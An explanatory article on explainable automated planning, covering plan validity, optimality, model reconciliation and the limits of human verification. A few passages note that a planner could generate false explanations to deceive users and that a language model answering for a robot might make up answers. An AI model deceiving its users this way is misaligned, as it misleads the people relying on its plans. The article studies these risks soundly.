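# Whether people can verify explanations of AI plans produced by complex models

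## What is an AI plan, and what would it mean to verify an explanation of one?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, the available actions and a goal, and produces a plan, which is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Researchers have built planners for household robots, deliveries, lifts, factories and electricity networks. Classical planners are search programs written specifically for planning, but large language models can now do similar work. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a test of both kinds on 360 newly generated tasks, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234.

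A good plan can still puzzle the person who has to rely on it, and research on explainable planning tries to help. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) sets a demanding standard for explanations. When someone asks "why this plan?" or "why not that one?", the explanation should let them work out that the plan solves the task as claimed, and verify that the alternative they had in mind (called the foil) either fails or is no better.

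People mostly ask for an explanation when a plan surprises them. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, describe a robot asked to load cups from a table into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer the table, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. In their survey of 33 people, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). A surprising plan can still be correct, since a robot that can't open a dishwasher with its hands full is right to open it first. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, compare seeing such a plan to watching a toddler make an optimal chess move. The surprise comes from what the observer believed beforehand. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) introduced the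 best-known explanation method, which corrects those beliefs until the plan is the best one according to them.

People also ask for explanations when a planner refuses a request. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) imagine a robot chef that reports that it cannot bake a cake, and a user who wants to know why. According to *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018), a planner's advice is most useful when it differs from what an expert would have done. That is also when the expert needs an explanation before approving it.

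Some evidence suggests that people want assurance more than reasons. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 participants, who also rated how much each question mattered. Participants gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical situations and how it makes sure its actions are correct. Why-questions, the main focus of explanation research, had the second-lowest average rating. The ranking is suggestive at best, because participants were reacting to short video clips and written reports rather than to a robot in their own kitchen.

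### The planning model

To say what checking would involve, one needs a definition of a plan. The usual notation describes a task by a planning model ⟨F, A, I, G⟩ together with a cost for each action:

- F is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the door is locked". A state is one way for all the facts to stand. Researchers write it as the set of facts that are true, and anything missing from the set counts as false.
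- A is the set of actions.
- I is the starting state.
- G is the goal, the set of facts that must be true at the end. Facts outside G may end up either way.
- C, the cost function, assigns each action a positive number, which might stand for time, money or energy.

Each action a has preconditions pre(a), the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out; add effects adds(a), the facts it makes true; and delete effects dels(a), the facts it makes false. In a state s the action is possible only if pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, if every precondition is among the facts true in s. The next state is then

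s′ = (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a).

An action removes the deleted facts, adds the new ones, and leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers usually write such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with one file for the general rules of a domain and another for the particular task.

A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. A plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

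### A plan worked by hand

Suppose a robot is in a hall outside a locked room, and someone wants it to go inside. A key hangs on a hook in the hall. The robot could also take a longer route through a back entrance that needs no key.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch key | in hall, key on hook | holding key | key on hook | 2 |
| unlock door | in hall, holding key, door locked | door unlocked | door locked | 1 |
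| enter room | in hall, door unlocked | in room | in hall | 1 |
| go round | in hall | in room | in hall | 6 |

The starting state is {in hall, key on hook, door locked} and the goal is {in room}. Take the plan "fetch key, unlock door, enter room":

1. Both preconditions of "fetch key" hold at the start. The next state is {in hall, door locked, holding key}.
2. "Unlock door" is now possible, and leads to {in hall, holding key, door unlocked}.
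3. "Enter room" is possible in turn, and leads to {holding key, door unlocked, in room}.

The final state contains "in room", so the plan is valid, at a cost of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

This model has exactly four valid plans. The one above costs 4. The robot could also go round at once (cost 6), go round after fetching the key (8), or go round after unlocking the door (9). The plan above is therefore optimal, but that result depends on the action costs. If every action cost 1, going round at once would be optimal because it takes only one step. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) point out in *Explainable Planning* that a longer plan may have a lower total cost than a shorter one, so nobody can answer "why is this plan better?" without first choosing a measure.

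The example also contains the simplest kind of explanation: the robot fetches the key because it will need it to open the door. Such links can be hard to see in a long plan. Fox and colleagues mention a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when the load is too heavy to allow the change.

### Two ways for a model to be complex

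The door puzzle has six facts, which allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A hundred facts allow about 10³⁰. Corrêa and colleagues generated tasks that include stacking problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. A person could understand any single line of such a model but could not work out what all the lines together imply. This is complexity in the sense of size. The inferential gap is the difference between how much reasoning the system can do over a model and how much the user can do. This gap exists between the robot chef and its user. The chef's full model covers recipes, arm movements and the chance of things slipping, and giving the user all of it would explain very little, although the actual obstacle is that the kitchen has no whisk.

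A learned model can be complex in a different way, because a neural network that has learned a skill from data may not contain a list of preconditions and effects for a user to read. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) builds a symbolic description of such an agent afterwards, in terms the user supplies. This description looks like an ordinary planning model, but it only approximates the learned one. If the approximation is poor, a user could check a plan against it carefully and still learn little about the agent.

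When a language model plans from a PDDL file, people can read the task but not the process that produces the plan. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the task files with random strings, which leaves the planning model formally unchanged. The classical planners performed exactly as before, but OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 205 solved tasks to 152. GPT-5 had evidently been using the meanings of words like "truck" and "drive" as well as the rules in the file, so the file does not fully explain how it reached its plans.

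### Four things to check

A validity check runs the plan forward, as in the numbered steps above. Software does this routinely. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) compares each action's preconditions with the current state, then checks whether the goal holds at the end. The plan "Fetch key, enter room" fails at the second step because the door is still locked. In "Fetch key, unlock door", the robot can carry out both actions, but the plan fails the goal check because the robot is still in the hall.

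An optimality check tests whether any valid plan has a lower cost. Going round at once is valid but fails this check, because it has a cost of 6 and a plan with a cost of 4 exists. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020), which measures plans by their length, divides the check into showing that the plan works and showing that no shorter plan does. The second part is a claim about plans that nobody has written down. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan in their comparison, so the solutions to their 245 solved tasks may not have the lowest possible cost. They add that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when a task requires an optimal plan.

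A faithfulness check compares the explanation with the system behind it. Suppose the robot goes the long way round and explains that the hook was empty, but its learned controller never uses the front door. The route works and the reason sounds sensible, but putting a key on the hook would not change the route. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati call this requirement soundness and give the example of a bank's system that refuses an applicant a loan for lack of collateral. If the applicant then provides collateral, the system should no longer refuse the loan. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model answering questions on a robot's behalf, without access to the robot's logs, might make up its answers.

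*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation's faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to whether it improves people's decisions. In the paper's example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. A person can check the answer by tracing the path with a finger, regardless of how the system found it.

But the argument does hold for validity, because the plan itself provides the evidence. It is weaker for optimality, because a plan doesn't show the alternatives, and a user who accepts that no better plan exists may be relying on the system's account of its own search. Fok and Weld also limit their claim to decisions about single cases, and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or predict how it will behave in other cases.

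An accuracy check tests whether the planning model matches the world. If the key on the hook belongs to the cellar, the three-step plan is still valid and optimal in the model, and an explanation can describe the model faithfully, but the robot will be stuck at the door. Fox and colleagues note that such mismatches often come to light too late for efficient replanning. They describe a partial remedy in ROSPlan, a planning system for robots, which lists the fixed facts that a plan's preconditions depend on and sends an alert if one of them changes. This would help if someone closed a corridor, but not with the cellar key, because the model had that fact wrong from the start.

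### Feeling sure and being able to tell

In the procedure that Chakraborti and colleagues describe, questions and answers continue until the person is satisfied. But psychologists have found that people tend to think they understand things better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts the classic experiment, by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers, wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and later rated their understanding again. The ratings dropped. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and it was larger for mechanisms than for procedures such as cooking pasta. A plan read as a list of steps is a procedure, so people may judge their understanding of it fairly well. Understanding why those steps are better than the alternatives seems more like understanding a mechanism,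 so people may overestimate it more, though this is a guess because the experiment did not involve AI plans.

The same thing happens with explanations of AI predictions. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers, all nontechnical, and found that they felt they understood a model less well once their understanding was examined. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational assistant. The assistant improved understanding and increased trust, but users of both clearly relied too much on the system, accepting its output when it was wrong, and a version with language model agents made this worse. He and Aishwarya suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth is the cause.

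A better measure is whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. Researchers can show people both kinds, with explanations, and count how often they accept the good plans and reject the bad ones. An explanation that raises acceptance of both has persuaded people without informing them. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from studies of AI-advised decisions, mostly about single predictions, and judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five. In all five, the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 showed a similar gain, but it also appeared when people saw only the system's recommendation and confidence score. Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves, after publication, so the split may be neater than it should be. One of the five involved solving mazes with a highlighted path, which is close to checking whether a short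 plan is valid.

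## How does model reconciliation explain a plan?

Before 2017, systems that explained their plans mostly did so in terms of their own planning models. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* calls this a "soliloquy". A developer who knows how the system works may be able to follow such an explanation. But most users understand the task differently, and an explanation that relies on facts they don't believe won't show them that the plan is right.

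The paper's example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, because it might otherwise topple over. To a user who doesn't know this, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. The robot could truthfully say that the step makes the next one possible, but in the user's model the next one was possible anyway. The user's model is missing one line, "moving requires a tucked arm". With that line added, no shorter plan works in the user's model either.

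A system can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan the user already expects. Such a plan is usually worse, and sometimes none exists. Model reconciliation instead keeps the original plan and corrects the user's model.

### The formal problem

Let M_R be the robot's planning model and M_H the user's model. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and counts as infinite if π is not valid there. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any valid plan in M. A model reconciliation problem consists of the two models and a plan π that is optimal in the first:

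C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R).

An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M_H into an updated model M′ in which π is optimal too:

C(π, M′) = C*(M′).

To define a correction, researchers rewrite each model as a set of short statements, such as "the starting state includes f", "action a requires f" or "action a costs 3". A correction changes the user's model by adding one statement that the robot's model contains or removing one that the robot's model lacks. The robot therefore never tells the user anything that contradicts its own model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* notes that without this rule a planner could look for false explanations and deceive people. The equation for M′ would not expose the deception, because a false correction can also make a plan optimal.

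*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) gives this definition. The 2017 version was weaker and required only that the corrections narrow the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest possible cost. Under the stricter version, answering "why this plan?" means comparing the plan with every possible alternative. If the user has only one alternative (a foil) in mind, π only needs to be valid in M′ and cost less than the foil.

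*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls the requirement that the plan be optimal generally questionable. It also points out that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities, so no algorithm could always meet the requirement for them.

### A robot in a damaged building

Sreedharan and colleagues often use the example of a rescue robot that scouts a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on a map. Suppose the robot has to reach a far room, and there are four routes.

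| Route | Cost | On the commander's map | In the robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | open | blocked |
| B | 6 | open | blocked |
| C | 9 | blocked by rubble | clear |
| D | 3 | solid wall | open through a hole, but too low for the robot |

The robot takes route C, the only one it can use. The commander sees it ignore two shorter routes and head for what she thinks is rubble. The two models differ in five facts:

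1. Route A is blocked.
2. Route B is blocked.
3. Route C is clear.
4. A hole has opened route D.
5. Route D requires a lower robot than this one.

The literature distinguishes four kinds of explanation, which pass on different selections of these facts.

| Explanation | Facts given | Best route on her updated map | Best route if she then hears of the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | 3 | A, cost 4 | D, cost 3 |
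| Minimally complete | 1, 2, 3 | C, cost 9 | D, cost 3 |
| Minimally monotonic | 1, 2, 3, 5 | C, cost 9 | C, cost 9 |
| Model patch | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | C, cost 9 | C, cost 9 |

A plan patch explanation covers only the differences that concern the plan's own actions. On a map, these are the differences along the chosen route, so the commander learns that route C is clear. She can now confirm that the plan works, but she still sees a route that costs 5 less. This is an incomplete explanation under the 2017 definition, but it doesn't qualify as an explanation under the 2021 one.

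A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal. Here that set has three corrections. Without fact 1 the commander would prefer route A, without fact 2 she would prefer route B, and without fact 3 she would think route C is impassable. She doesn't need facts 4 and 5, because her map shows only a wall where route D would be.

Suppose a colleague later tells her only about the hole. Her map now has a route of cost 3, and nothing on it shows that the robot is too tall. The plan looks wrong again, although everything she has learned is true. The explanation would still have held if she had heard fact 5 alone, or facts 4 and 5 together.

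A minimally monotonic explanation guards against this. It is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal whichever of the remaining differences the user discovers. Here it adds fact 5, so when the commander hears of the hole, she already knows the robot can't get through. Adding fact 4 instead would fail because it would immediately open route D. The drawback of adding fact 5 is that she has to take in a height limit for a passage that, as far as she knows, doesn't exist.

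A model patch explanation lists every difference between the planner's model and the person's. Finding them requires no search, and nothing the person later learns about the planner's model can invalidate the explanation. For a realistic model, though, the list may be far too long to read.

In this example the minimally monotonic explanation contains the minimally complete one, but it doesn't always. Suppose the Fetch robot's user has learned that moving requires a tucked arm, and then hears that it also requires a lowered torso. The user doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan now seems to lack a step. The minimally monotonic explanation uses two other facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

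### Searching for the corrections

Five differences give 2⁵ = 32 models, from the user's own to the robot's. The algorithm for a minimally complete explanation searches through them:

1. Start with the user's model and no corrections.
2. Take the untested model with the fewest corrections.
3. Run a planner on it. If π costs no more than the best plan the planner finds, return the corrections and stop.
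4. Otherwise, create a new model for each further correction that is possible, and go back to step 2.

The algorithm tries small sets first, so the first set that works is as small as possible. In the building example, a blind search would fail with the 1 model that has no corrections, the 5 that have one and the 10 that have two before it reached the right set of three.

A shortcut is to prioritize corrections that concern the robot's plan or the plan the user would currently expect. At first, those plans are routes C and A. Once the model shows route A as blocked, the user would expect route B, so fact 2 becomes relevant. Facts 4 and 5 never become relevant, because no expected plan uses route D. If the search ignores all irrelevant corrections, it tests only 6 models.

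To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the search starts from the robot's model and withholds facts. The plan remains valid and optimal without fact 4, but withholding any other single fact makes it invalid or no longer optimal, so the search can skip every larger set of withheld facts that includes one of those. The facts it cannot withhold (1, 2, 3 and 5) form the explanation.

Each test in step 3 requires solving a planning problem, and every additional difference doubles the number of models. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* reports search times for four block-stacking problems. With three differences the search took between 2 and 19 seconds, and with ten it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours.

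The savings in length also varied. Planetary rover problems needed only one or two corrections out of ten, while delivery problems needed four or five out of five. The researchers made the "user's models" by deleting random parts of the robot's model. People's misunderstandings probably aren't random, so these ratios may not hold for real users.

The paper also offers a faster approximation, which replaces the optimality test with three easier ones. The plan must be valid in the updated model. Either it must have a lower cost than it had in the user's model, or the plan the user expected must no longer work. Each action in the plan being explained must contribute something that plan needs. In the building example, fact 3 alone could pass all three tests, because it reduces the cost of the robot's plan from infinity to 9. The commander would then get the plan patch explanation, and route A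 would still look better to her.

### Turning the search into a game

Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, look for a better method than searching model by model. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which presumably makes it harder than NP-complete problems. The question is whether some set of corrections leaves no better plan available, and ruling out better plans is the main difficulty.

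Stackelberg planning suits questions of this form. It involves two agents, a leader who acts first and a follower who then tries to reach a goal, and the leader wins by making that goal unreachable. Sreedharan and Bercher set the game up with two copies of the user's starting state, and they measure a plan's cost by its number of actions:

1. The leader makes up to k corrections, which change both copies.
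2. The leader carries out the robot's plan on the first copy.
3. The follower wins if the plan failed there, or if the follower can reach the original goal on the second copy in fewer actions than the plan used.

If the follower cannot win, the leader's corrections are a valid explanation. In the building example, with each unit of cost treated as one action, the leader needs three corrections. With only two, the follower can always win by pointing to route A, route B or the rubble on route C. The follower's optimality check runs inside the software, where the user doesn't see it.

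Sreedharan and Bercher tested the method on 100 problems from four standard domains, with a 30-minute limit per problem. The Stackelberg planner and a blind search both solved all 100. The method from *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* solved 70, and a second translation, for planners that handle actions with uncertain outcomes, solved 18.

The 100 problems came in 20 groups of five. The Stackelberg planner was faster on average in ten groups, and the blind search was faster in the other ten. In the largest problems, the blind search took about 50 seconds and the Stackelberg planner about 328. Sreedharan and Bercher attribute this to the short explanations, which averaged fewer than four corrections in every group, so the blind search never had to go deep. The Stackelberg planner may do better when users are wrong about more things, but these tests can't show whether it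 does.

### Where the user's model comes from

All of these algorithms take the user's model, M_H, as an input. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head", so M_H is the robot's estimate of what the user believes. In the rescue case, M_H is easy to estimate because everyone starts with the same blueprint, and the robot can treat whatever it has discovered since as the differences between its model and the user's. In other settings, a system might infer the model from plans it has observed.

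A user's questions also give evidence of what she believes. If the commander asks "why not route A?", she presumably thinks route A is open. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) mentions a 2018 method that estimates the user's model from the foil, which is the alternative she asks about.

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) lists access to the user's model among the implicit assumptions of model reconciliation. Another assumption is that the robot's own model is correct. If someone has cleared route A without the robot's knowledge, the explanation will replace the commander's true belief about the route with a false one, and the plan will look optimal to her when it isn't.

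When the robot is unsure what the user believes, it can work with a set of possible models. Each statement that the user may or may not believe doubles the number of models. A conformant explanation is a single set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in all of them. Sreedharan and colleagues find one using only two models. The easiest model includes every helpful fact the user might believe and only the obstacles the user definitely believes exist. The hardest includes every obstacle the user might believe exists and only the helpful facts the user definitely believes. If the plan is valid in the hardest model, it is valid in all of them. If it is optimal in the easiest, no other model can contain a better plan, because that plan would work in the easiest model too. With 16 possible models, this method took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for treating each model separately.

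Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the commander has heard of the hole. In the easiest model, she has heard of it, so a conformant explanation must include fact 5, the height limit. If she hasn't heard of the hole, she doesn't need that fact, and Sreedharan and colleagues worry that unnecessary information may annoy people and reduce their trust. They suggest that the robot ask questions first and explain only what the answers show is needed. Here, though, asking "do you know about the hole?" would tell her about it, and the robot would then have to mention the height limit anyway.

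Vasileiou and colleagues use probabilities instead. They look for explanations that make the conclusion more probable given what the user may believe, and that conflict as little as possible with those beliefs.

### Predicting surprise

The user's model may not be available in written form. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, replace it with a learned predictor. Given one step of the robot's behaviour and a set of messages the user has read, it predicts whether the step will still seem inexplicable to the user. The system then picks the messages that best balance the effort of communicating against the number of steps that remain inexplicable.

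The researchers tested the idea with 45 crowd workers, who watched a warehouse robot carry a box. The box was fragile, so the robot took a detour to an inspection station. Participants watched eight runs and marked the steps they found inexplicable. After the first run, they received explanatory messages in random order. The researchers excluded seven people who had found nothing inexplicable in the first run. A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's answers reached an average cross-validation score of 0.935. It predicted that telling people fragile boxes need inspection at the station would be enough to explain the detour. People could apparently work out that this box was fragile, so the explanation could be shorter than the minimally complete one.

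The score may overstate how well this would work elsewhere. All the participants received the same briefing and a practice test so that they would start with similar ideas, and a high score is easier to reach if few steps puzzle anyone. The method also has a different aim, because it looks for messages that stop people being puzzled and doesn't test whether the plan is optimal in anyone's model. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't require the messages to be true, and they call the similarity between generating explanations and generating lies troubling.

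### Finding out through dialogue

A robot can also discover the user's model by talking to the user. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), Dung and Son describe a method in which the robot proposes an explanation, the user evaluates it, and the robot uses that evaluation to form its next proposal. The method requires both sides to share a vocabulary, communicate perfectly and tell the truth. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) also does not assume that the user's model is known in advance. It lets the two sides exchange formal arguments and gives guarantees about when the dialogue ends and succeeds.

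Dialogue requires a recipient who is available to answer. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) deals with reports for a worker who will take over a task later. That worker may not be known yet, and the system can't ask them questions before it writes the report. The paper's method therefore tries to establish the state of the task instead of modelling the recipient.

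*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the dialogue between a wheelchair-mounted robot arm and its user, who has severe motor impairments. A user might ask why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". The language model identifies the action and the object, then searches the robot's records for an explanation. The robot may have no record of that kind of object, or may not have located one. It may not have learned the action, or the action may have an unmet precondition. If nothing is wrong, the robot reports that it can do the task.

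The user can then contradict the robot. If it refuses to open a drawer because its model lists the drawer as already open, the user can answer that the drawer is closed, and the system overwrites the robot's model. In ordinary model reconciliation, only the user's model changes. Here the user also checks the robot's model for accuracy, and can see the drawer while doing so. The system accepts the correction without checking it, so a mistaken user would introduce an error.

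This is model reconciliation in a looser sense than the 2021 definition. The robot schedules one action at a time and explains why that action is unavailable, so its explanations don't involve optimality. Besch and colleagues leave explanations of optimal plans for future work.

They tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. Its explanations were correct in 100% of cases when the robot had failed to locate an object, and in 79% when a precondition was unmet. Its suggestions for fixing a problem were correct in 78%. Many of the errors came from unusual names in the robot's records. For example, the records listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the accuracy of explanations for unmet preconditions from 79% to 92%.

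One of the researchers judged which answers were correct, as did the language model that had produced them, and the two agreed closely. No outside users took part, and the experimenters themselves put the questions to the real robot. Besch and colleagues propose a user study of whether people find the method helpful and trust the robot more. It would be at least as useful to test whether people notice wrong explanations, since about one in five of the precondition explanations was wrong before the researchers added the dictionary.

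## Does model reconciliation assume that the user can check the plan?

A model reconciliation explanation succeeds if the plan π is optimal in M′, the user's model after the corrections. Software can establish this without anyone reading the explanation. To be convinced on good grounds, the user has to absorb the corrections so that M′ is what she now believes, have some reason to accept them as true, and work out that no other plan in M′ is better than π. If she skips the last step, she may still agree with the planner, but she would have agreed just as readily with the second-best plan.

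Model reconciliation does assume that the user can check the plan, and the paper that introduced it says so. How much this matters depends on how hard the plan is to check.

### What the original papers assume

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the software explains the Fetch robot's plan with a line of code, "MOVE_LOC1_LOC2-has-precondition-HAND-TUCKED". It adds this line to its copy of the user's model and treats the updated model as what the user now believes. One of the paper's four requirements is that explanations be concise, because people find long ones harder to work into their thinking. But the paper measures conciseness by counting corrections, all weighted equally. Chakraborti and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which people valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory, so a simple count probably misses some of what matters to users.

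Another of the four requirements, computability, concerns the planner's effort in producing an explanation. The remaining two, completeness and monotonicity, concern whether the plan is optimal in M′ and stays optimal as the user learns more. None of the four covers the user's effort in reasoning over M′.

The paper treats acceptance as the user's choice. She can adopt the corrections or dispute them, and a dispute might end with the robot changing its own model. The definition covers only the case where she adopts them, and it gives her no reason to do so. The commander outside the damaged building can't see whether the rubble on route C is gone, so she has only the robot's word that the route is clear. Every correction has to agree with the robot's model, but she can't inspect that model either.

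The paper's most explicit assumption is about reasoning. Just after comparing the types of explanation, it states that the user's planning ability is the same as the planner's, so that "the human can compute the optimal plan". This assumption comes from the paper's starting idea that an optimal plan needs no explanation for someone with the same model and reasoning ability as the planner. If the reasoning ability is assumed to be the same, a puzzled user must have a different model, and correcting that model should remove the confusion.

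In their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues say that the method assumes a perfectly rational user, "which isn't necessarily true". They answer that studies have found the explanations useful anyway, and that one could use more realistic assumptions about the plans a user expects without changing the algorithms much. They also say that an explanation must bring the robot and the user to agree that the plan is the best choice, which they take to mean that the plan must be optimal in the user's updated model. But a plan can be optimal in that model without the user realizing it, and the user can agree that a plan is best without having checked.

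The notation in Chakraborti and colleagues' survey makes the difference easy to see. Write A for the planner's reasoning and A_H for the user's.

- In model reconciliation, A must arrive at π when it is applied to M′.
- In what the survey calls inference reconciliation, the user has the right model but cannot work through it unaided. With the help of the explanation, A_H must arrive at π from the robot's model.

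The commander has good grounds to be convinced only if A_H arrives at π from M′. The condition for model reconciliation doesn't guarantee this, because it involves only A. Researchers have started to combine the two approaches, according to the survey.

### How hard each check is

Suppose the damaged building is larger than before. The robot passes 12 junctions on its way to the far room, and at each one it can take either of two corridors that lead towards the room. That gives 2¹² = 4,096 routes, and the robot proposes one of them.

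The commander checks that the route is valid by following it on her map and confirming that 12 corridors are open. If she checks that it is optimal by going through the alternatives, she has to compare it with every other route.

| Junctions | Corridors to follow (validity) | Routes to compare (optimality) | Time for the comparison at ten seconds per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 4,096 | about 11 hours |
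| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | about 121 days |

Eight more junctions add eight steps to the validity check and multiply the number of routes by 256.

The explanation might be a single correction, the shortest possible kind, such as "the left corridor at junction 5 is blocked". This correction rules out only half of the 4,096 routes, which leaves 2,048. The length of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how much checking remains.

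Checking whether a plan is valid is not always easy for people either. Corrêa and colleagues' test included plans of more than 1,000 steps. At ten seconds a step, checking one would take nearly three hours, and the reader would have to keep track of every fact that changed. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that even people who have the exact model may misjudge a plan's validity. Still, the work of checking grows only in proportion to the plan's length.

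The commander doesn't need to list all 4,096 routes if the two corridors at each junction meet again before the next one. She can compare each pair and pick the shorter corridor, which takes 12 comparisons. But this method only works if the choices are independent. Suppose the left corridor at junction 3 is 2 units longer than the right one but contains a key to a door at junction 9 that saves 5 units. Comparing only the pairs, she would choose the right corridor at junction 3 and accept a route 3 units longer than the best one. She can easily allow for one such link once she has noticed it, but with a dozen of them, she may have to compare combinations of choices.

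There is probably no general way round this. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a task has any valid plan is PSPACE-complete for planning models with preconditions and effects like those of the door puzzle. Every known algorithm for such problems takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the task in the worst case.

If actions can have different costs, checking whether a plan is optimal is at least as hard as telling whether a task can be solved. Any task can be given an extra action that achieves the goal immediately but costs more than any plan that never revisits a state. The one-step plan using that action is optimal only if the original task has no valid plan, so a quick way to check optimality in every case would also give a quick way to tell whether any task can be solved. If every action costs the same, the check is easier in theory, because a better plan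 would have to be shorter. Anyone who finds a shorter plan can quickly prove that it exists by writing it down, but no known method always gives an equally quick proof that no shorter plan exists.

The same difficulty affects a planner's claim that a task is impossible. When the robot chef reports that it can't bake a cake, it is claiming that every sequence of actions it might try would fail. This claim has a short proof, because the kitchen has no whisk, but other claims of impossibility may not have one.

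For hybrid systems, which have continuously changing quantities, even software can't always determine whether a plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* points out that solvability, like optimal planning, is undecidable for these systems in general. If a planner finds no plan, there may be none, or the planner may have reached the limits of what it can decide. Exceptions include timed automata (systems whose only continuous quantities are clocks), for which solvability is decidable but PSPACE-complete. As a partial substitute, the thesis offers proofs that no plan exists within a fixed bound, but the user still doesn't know whether one exists beyond it.

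*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, which introduced the approach, calls checking optimality the "biggest bottleneck" in the search for explanations, and its experiments ran on a 12-core machine with 64 GB of memory. It seems odd to assume that the user can do this check when the paper's faster approximation replaces it with easier ones to reduce computation.

Accuracy is also hard to check because it requires observation. However well the commander reasons about her map, she can't work out from it whether the rubble is gone, so someone has to look.

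### The inferential gap as an objection

Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni raised the problem in 2018, in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*. They considered tasks where the model is well defined but produces too many possible states for a person to survey. They claimed that model reconciliation cannot provide explanations that people understand well if the model is complex enough. They proposed to let the user suggest a different action and then compare the resulting plan with the original.

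The paper states the claim in one sentence, without a supporting argument, and leaves user studies for later. But an argument is easy to construct. If the commander had an exact copy of the robot's map, with all 20 junctions, her model would match the robot's, and the plan would already be optimal in hers. The search for a minimally complete explanation would stop at once and return an empty explanation. She might still have no idea why the robot turns left at junction 7, but if she asked, the method would provide no explanation.

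As a general claim, though, the objection goes too far. A warehouse robot's model might contain thousands of shelves and boxes, but a user might be puzzled only because she doesn't know that the robot has to tuck in its arm before moving. One correction would resolve this, regardless of the number of boxes. The complexity that matters is that of the part of the model she has to reason about to answer her question, and that part can be small even when the whole model is enormous.

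In a 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues, three of the four researchers who introduced model reconciliation, acknowledge that the original work assumed users who could reason as well as the planner. They add that much of the research on explainable planning has been about users who can't. In their account, users need explanations both because their models differ from the planner's and because their own reasoning is limited.

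*Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025), which shares two authors with the 2017 paper, starts from the inferential gap. Sreedharan and colleagues describe it as naive to give people a readable model and expect them to work out the rest, since the problem may be too complex for them. They also define the gap formally. Let κ be a claim about a model, such as "no route costs less than 9", and let Comp(M, κ) be the time someone needs to establish whether κ holds in model M. The value is infinite if they can't do it at all. A gap exists if

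Comp_sys(M, κ) ≠ Comp_H(M, κ),

where the first function describes the system and the second the human user. The definition allows for claims that people can check faster than the system, but the paper is mainly concerned with claims that take people longer. It looks for simplified models in which Comp_H is smaller.

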